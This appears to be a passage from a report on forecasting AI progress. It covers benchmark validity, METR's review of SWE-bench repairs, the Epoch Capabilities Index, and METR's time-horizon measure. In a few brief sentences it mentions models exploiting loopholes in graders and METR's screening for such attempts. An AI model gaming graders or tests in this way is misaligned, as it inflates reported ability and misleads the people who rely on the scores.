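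The choice of tasks can weaken validity in ways that are easy to overlook. Students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

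The name SWE-bench Verified suggests that a model with a score of 60% can fix 60% of the faults in real software projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how far this is from true. Four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

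After this adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted only about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the fault. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had only one try, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after reviewers comment on it.

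The evidence that the slope was also wrong is much weaker. The acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. With only the record-setting models included, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the acceptance rate rose faster than the score. Even if the difference is real, the problem may not have been growing. If maintainers always accept half of the repairs that pass, the acceptance rate will rise by half as many points as the score, even though both grow by the same percentage.

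METR's data also seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two samples differ. The maintainers looked at failed repairs for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a good repair, while OpenAI found that more than half of the tasks it audited had tests that would reject one. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR's repairs came partly from weaker models, which fail many fair tasks too. With only 27 tasks, the true rate in METR's sample could also be nearly 20%.

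### When errors cancel and when they don't

An imperfect benchmark can still be useful for comparing models if they all take the same test under the same conditions, because the same wrong answer keys and unfair tasks count against all of them. On the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, all seven models gained points and their order stayed the same. Balunovic and colleagues likewise found rank correlations above 0.8 between the results of three mathematics contests that share no problems.

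The defence works for rankings and partly for trends. An error that lowers every score by the same fraction doesn't change a trend's direction, and a forecaster can often correct for it. But the error must be the same for all models, and even wrong answer keys only roughly meet that condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correction added 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, narrowing the gap between them by almost 4 points.

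Contamination can only affect models trained after a test's publication, and it affects some developers' models more than others. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and mentions memorisation as a possible reason. The difference is small enough to be noise. If it is real, a forecaster who relied on SWE-bench Pro alone would have seen a larger acceleration than the other tests showed.

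Using the same test for every model also can't remove errors that grow as models improve. If newer models are better at finding loopholes in a flawed grader, their scores will be inflated more than older models' scores, and the trend will overstate progress. The forecaster then has to repair the grader and retest the old models, or check the trend against new tasks.

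## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A forecaster who replaces a benchmark that is no longer useful can't simply continue the old trend line, because 40% on the new test may take more ability than 90% on the old one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Testing specialists handle it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks, using each AI model's scores on many tests to estimate its latent capability, which can't be observed directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of their method.

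### From a table of scores to a scale

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself with a consistent set-up. The others came from outside sources, which often use different scaffolds for different models.

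The estimation then takes four steps:

1. Leave out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it says too little about how the tests compare.
2. Assume that each score follows the logistic curve, with a capability C for the model and a difficulty D and slope a for the benchmark. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks, that makes 255 unknown numbers.
3. Set all capabilities and difficulties to 0 and all slopes to 1, and let a computer adjust them until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
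4. Fix the zero and the unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes nothing either. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit doesn't use release dates or information about computing power, so any steady rise in capabilities over time would be a result, not an assumption of the method.

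### Two tests and a shared model

A small example with two benchmarks shows how to compare models despite missing scores. Three imaginary models, Early, Link and Late, came out over three years, and only Link was tested on both benchmarks.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | no score |
| Link | 90% | 10% |
| Late | no score | 50% |

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1. Early scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0. Link scores 90% on the old test, or log-odds of 2.2, so its capability is 2.2. Link scores 10% on the new test, or log-odds of −2.2, so that test's difficulty is 2.2 units above Link's capability, at 4.4. Late scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4.4. Late never took the old test, but the formula predicts a score of about 99%.

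Now suppose Link was unlucky on the old test and should have scored 95%. Its capability becomes 2.9, and the new test's difficulty and Late's capability both become 5.1. Progress from Early to Late rises from 1.5 to 1.7 units a year. Every other model that took only the new test also moves up by 0.7 units, so the gaps between those models stay the same. The whole error appears where the two tests are joined, and it can look like a sudden jump or a pause in progress.

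If the link models' errors are independent, using nine of them instead of one cuts the typical error at the join to a third. Adding link models doesn't reduce errors they all share. For example, if 5% of the old test's answer keys are wrong, its ceiling is 95%, and a score of 90% corresponds to a true capability of 2.9. The formula would underestimate every link model that scored near the top of the old test, and therefore all the newer models too.

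A single link model also isn't enough to estimate the new test's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, Link's score of 10% would mean that the new test's difficulty is only 1.1 units above Link's capability, and Late's capability would be 3.3 instead of 4.4. A second link model can distinguish between these slopes. A model that scores 95% on the old test should score 19% on the new test if the slope is 1, and 33% if the slope is 2.

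GPT-5 mini links two real benchmarks in data published by Epoch AI. It scored 78% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the American math olympiad's qualifying contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. This link is useful because neither score is close to 0% or 100%. The newest tests have few such links. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates of these tests' difficulty are too high, because hardly any model has done well on the tests yet.

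### The trend and its forecasts

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend gives a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028, roughly three such steps above GPT-5.

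On average, the estimates account for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimates were fitted to these same scores, so the percentages provide little evidence of how well the method forecasts.

Ho and colleagues checked the forecasting on one past date, September 2024, which they chose as the hardest case because it came just before the first reasoning models. They found that extending the trend from that date would have slightly underestimated the following year, but the shortfall may have been more than slight. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, capability rose by 0.84 units. At the pace they estimate for the time before April 2024, it would have risen by 0.40. The September forecast did better than that because it already included some months of faster progress.

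### Estimating algorithmic progress

A long series of capabilities also helps to separate two causes of progress, more computing power for training and better methods. Ho and colleagues use the equation

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, k is the gain from more of them, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, give values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and an average of 0.168.

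With k fixed at 0.168, a model's capability and training computation determine its b. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The ln F needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year, so developers need about one-sixth as much computation as the year before. Better methods alone would account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress.

The central estimate deserves little trust because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues can't explain the odd result from Llama 3.1. They also assume that k is the same for small and very large training runs, but they can't test this with their data.

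### How soon would an acceleration show?

If AI systems start to speed up AI research, the best scores should begin to rise faster. Ho and colleagues ran simulations to see how soon their method would detect this. In the simulations, capabilities rise steadily until a certain date and then at least twice as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant pace. They generate noisy scores from these trends and estimate capabilities from those scores with their usual method. Then they fit two straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models, placing the bend where it fits best, and count an acceleration as detected if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

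At a realistic noise level, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. A fourfold or eightfold speed-up took almost as long to detect. Noise had a much larger effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half to four times the realistic level.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, an alarm raises that chance only to 23%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

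On the real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 just missed the threshold of 2, so the bend did not formally count as a detection, but the shortfall is too small to be meaningful given the noise.

### The index today

The current ECI fits the same curve with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so perfect scores on easy tests don't count towards the four. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Globaia reports that Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR used in a November 2026 assessment of the company's research.

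The 20 points between the two fixed models correspond to 0.84 units on the original scale, so a pace of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The table shows some values from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
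| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

A straight line fitted to 13 record-setting reasoning models rises 14 points a year, while one fitted to ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises 6. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the other, so the change was a jump as well as a faster pace.

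Extended to 1 January 2027, the reasoning line reaches 170, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 166 to 176. Recent data fit the line reasonably well. By mid-August 2026 the line had reached 164.5, and the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. That 2-point gap is well under the 4 points the interval allows below the line.

The index can also convert such a forecast into a score on a particular test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. A model at 170 points should score 1/(1 + exp(−0.08 × 24.6)), or about 88%, and the range from 166 to 176 corresponds to 84% to 92%. The true uncertainty is larger because models with the same ECI score differently on WeirdML. The conversion can be far off for a single subject, as it was for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

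Forecasters can use the index to estimate how hard a test that doesn't exist yet should be, but not what questions it would contain. If the best models reach 170 points, the most informative test will have a difficulty of about 170.

Small differences between the leading models' index values mean little. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the index changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Some of the leads were tiny. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.1 points below GPT-5 to 2.5 points above it. Index values also change when Epoch AI adds data, even for models with no new benchmark scores, because it estimates all the values together. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in Epoch AI's earlier analysis and 153.1 in September.

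### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with log-odds, this equality depends on the choice of the logistic curve, which treats a rise from 95% to 98% on a test as about equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. On the complementary log-log, another S-shaped curve that statisticians often use, the first rise is less than half as large as the second.

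Using many tests helps somewhat in measuring how far apart models are in ability. The same two models may score near the top of an easy test and in the middle of a hard one, and both tests should imply the same gap between them. But this check only works if the curve relating ability to score is the same for every test, apart from its position and steepness. Wrong answer keys, lucky guesses and uneven mixtures of easy and hard tasks all change the curve's shape, and these problems vary from test to test. If each test can have a differently shaped curve, the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

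How much an ECI point changes a model's odds of success also depends on the benchmark's slope. Gaining 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and by 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

The objection doesn't affect rankings, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. It also barely affects dating, which means finding when the best models had the same capability as a given model. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 155.2 points, and the frontier trend passed that value in December 2025, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind. The uncertainty interval around the model's score gives a lag of about six to nine months. If Epoch AI stretched the scale, DeepSeek's score and the frontier's past scores would move together, so the date would stay almost the same.

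Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Dating models by their scores may therefore understate how far behind models like DeepSeek's are.

Claims about the speed of progress are the most affected, because a different curve would give a different ratio between the old pace and the new. The jump that came with reasoning models is more certain, because it shows up in a comparison that doesn't require the steps on the scale to be equal. GPT-4.5, the last model to set a record without reasoning, only roughly matched o1-mini, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

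Forecasts can also partly avoid this problem. A straight-line forecast on the ECI assumes that progress looks regular on that scale, and forecasters can check this by using the line to predict scores on real tests. If the predictions keep proving accurate, forecasters don't need to know whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability.

### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

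Another objection is that the choice of tests may have tilted the index towards the strengths of newer models. People who build benchmarks want to distinguish between the best models of the day, and Epoch AI prefers tests that are not yet saturated. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 on, just as developers began to train models for such tasks.

Suppose reasoning ability improves by 3 units a year and everything else by 1. An index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to three-quarters, the index rises by 2.5 units a year, although neither is improving any faster. Ho and colleagues concede that the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the answers stayed the same.

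Steeper tests could have a similar effect. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards tend to have steeper slopes in the index than older ones. The fit is meant to allow for this, but both versions of the method restrain extreme slopes. If a test's true slope is 2 and the fitted slope is 1.5, a rise of 3 in log-odds represents 1.5 units of ability but appears in the index as 2. Steeper tests could also explain why scores on single benchmarks have risen faster since 2024, because the yearly gain in log-odds is the slope times the yearly gain in ability.

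METR's time horizons also started growing faster that year. But the best models were then moving from METR's short, simple tasks to its longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. Both measures may therefore show the same false acceleration, caused by a change of test, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Epoch AI's report of April 2026 is the most careful attempt to establish whether the acceleration was real. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions and an index based only on WeirdML. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a certain date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by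 their error over the next six months.

On three of the four measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the report doesn't settle on a growth rate. The result also held when the researchers filled in daily values between releases to avoid mistaking a burst of frequent releases for faster progress.

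WeirdML, the measure that uses a single test throughout, showed no acceleration. This is what one would expect if changing tests had caused the acceleration in the other measures, but there are other possible explanations. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

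The other three measures can't rule out the objection. The mathematics index works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, but it too joins an older test to newer, harder ones. Better tests of the release schedule or the shape of the curve don't help if the tasks changed. A fixed set of tasks in many subjects would help, but it would have to be easy enough for the models of 2023 and hard enough for those of 2026, and hardly any benchmark has that range.

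The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model on the non-reasoning line. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch, and its score is about 3 points above Epoch AI's own trend line. Starting from such a high score makes the non-reasoning line flatter, which may explain part of the difference between its 6 points a year and the reasoning models' 14. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, nearly as much as the reasoning models gain in a year. Two models are weak evidence for a slope, though, and the April report's finding depends less on GPT-4 because it also included a 2022 value for GPT-3.5.

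Reasoning models far outscored earlier ones on the same HMMT contest problems, so the jump in mathematics was real. Epoch AI warns that its evidence for acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where training is easier because computers can check the answers. A general doubling of the pace of AI progress remains unproven.

Rankings and dates depend less on the choice of tests, but they still depend on it. A new batch of programming tests would favor models that are good at programming and make the others look worse and further behind. But models that took the same tests and differ by many points would mostly keep their order.

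### One ability or several?

The ECI gives each model a single number, which describes some models poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

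*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much a single number leaves out. Zhu used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, where the same operator runs every test. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some of these are the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tool use, such as GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then tested whether these four "economic" benchmarks measure something separate.

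The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests share, and the standard rule for deciding how many to keep retained only one. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

The predictive test instead favoured three factors. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors 81%. The three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 on standardised scores, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

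These results are compatible because a predictive test can detect a much weaker pattern than the structural rule can. The structural rule keeps a second factor only if it is stronger than one that random data of the same size would produce. On the date-adjusted data, that threshold was 1.57 and the second factor reached 0.91. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information isn't specifically about economic work.

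The predictive result holds for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, so it is still unclear whether academic tests alone would predict economic ones equally well.

A single number seems good enough for ranking models in general, since it captures most of the differences between them. But a buyer who wants a model for one kind of work is better served by tests of that work. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

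Dates become less precise because a single date averages over differences between skills. A model can be three months behind in programming and a year behind in vision.

Measuring the speed of progress is again the least reliable use of a general index. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor, so part of what looks like one general ability may be many abilities that improved over the same years. Removing the effect of release date lowered the dominant factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval is so wide that the true change could be zero. If the abilities are partly separate, they can accelerate separately, and a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving at programming will learn more from an index of programming tests than from the general one.

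## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, human working time, whereas a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no meaning outside the index. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually much less time.

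### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps in software work that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are RE-Bench's machine-learning research problems, each counted as taking eight hours. The examples below show the range.

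| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the script from a list of four files |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster |

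METR paid contractors to attempt the longer tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

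The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two attempts took one hour and four hours, the length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Only about half of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours, and a model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

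### Running the models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization currently evaluates a model. Staff first run the new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task in the main set, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have exploited a loophole, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR calculates the result.

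Measuring a model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. The model with the highest published time horizon may therefore not be the most capable one.

### From successes to a time horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

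chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a single task.

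The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

1. Rearranging the formula gives 1/p − 1 = (t/h)^b.
2. Solving for t gives p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b).

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon if h = 12 hours and b = 0.6 | Horizon if h = 12 hours and b = 1 |
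|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

The bottom row is only a calculation. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could succeed on 99% of the tasks at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

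To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues draw random samples of the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, then fit the curve again. They repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The range accounts for the chance that METR picked unusually easy or hard tasks, but not for errors in the human times.

### Doubling every seven months

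Kwa and colleagues measured 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for the models, and the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

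The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look too short, and the real growth would be faster than the published trend.

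The slope is much less certain over short periods. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, half the long-run figure. On SWE-bench Verified, which comes with rough estimates of how long each repair should take, the doubling time was about 70 days. Kwa and colleagues suspect that those estimates are too low for the easiest repairs, which would shorten the weaker models' horizons and make the trend too steep.

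### Joining the old tasks to the new

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller effect than changing the tasks.

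METR tested 14 of its 33 models again. The table shows some of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looks faster on the new tasks. The first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 5.7 doublings of task length apart on the original suite and 6.5 on version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

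Joining two tests on the ECI requires models with scores on both. METR doesn't need such models because its old and new task suites use the same unit, human time. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to run in the new set-up, so METR kept their old horizons and put them on the same trend line as the new horizons of later models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

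Sharing a unit doesn't guarantee that results from the old and new suites are comparable, however. The measured time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions were 0.6 and 1.2 doublings shorter on the new suite. If GPT-3.5's horizon would have fallen as much, the combined line understates the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But it might not have fallen at all, because GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds depends mainly on the single-step tasks, and all the added tasks came from HCAST. Finding out would require running the old models on the new tasks.

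The next table compares the doubling times and converts them into growth per year.

| Suite and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year affects the forecast more than the choice of suite. On version 1.1, extending the trend since 2024 gives about two and a half times as much growth in a year as extending the trend since 2023.

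The ECI gives a similar pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which almost exactly matches the trend since 2023 on version 1.1. This checks consistency but isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

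### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans 16 months of progress. Its upper end is also more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

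The assumed shape had already caused a mistake. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common way to avoid extreme estimates, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that correcting the mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

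METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, where it had occasionally failed. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

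A model's horizon also depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in version 1.1. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench, and it succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the results may well be genuine. Even so, a horizon that changes this much because of a handful of tasks is a poor basis for a forecast.

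The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy list are likely to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. The correction is very uncertain because the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

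| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Private tasks and correction for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

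Every alternative gives a 50% horizon within METR's interval but below 12 hours. The version with the same steepness for all models deserves particular weight because it made the best predictions when METR left whole families of tasks out of the fit. A forecast that started from 12 hours therefore probably started too high, at least on this suite.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year was already too long for the suite to measure reliably.

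### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Their method, in outline, has three steps:

1. Estimate how difficult each task is for AI from which models solve it, much as the ECI does for whole benchmarks.
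2. Fit a flexible curve that shows how this difficulty rises with human time.
3. For each model, find the human time at which the curve gives it an even chance of success.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the models, a typical half-hour task was barely harder than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

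Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fit. Two versions of their method predicted the results better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

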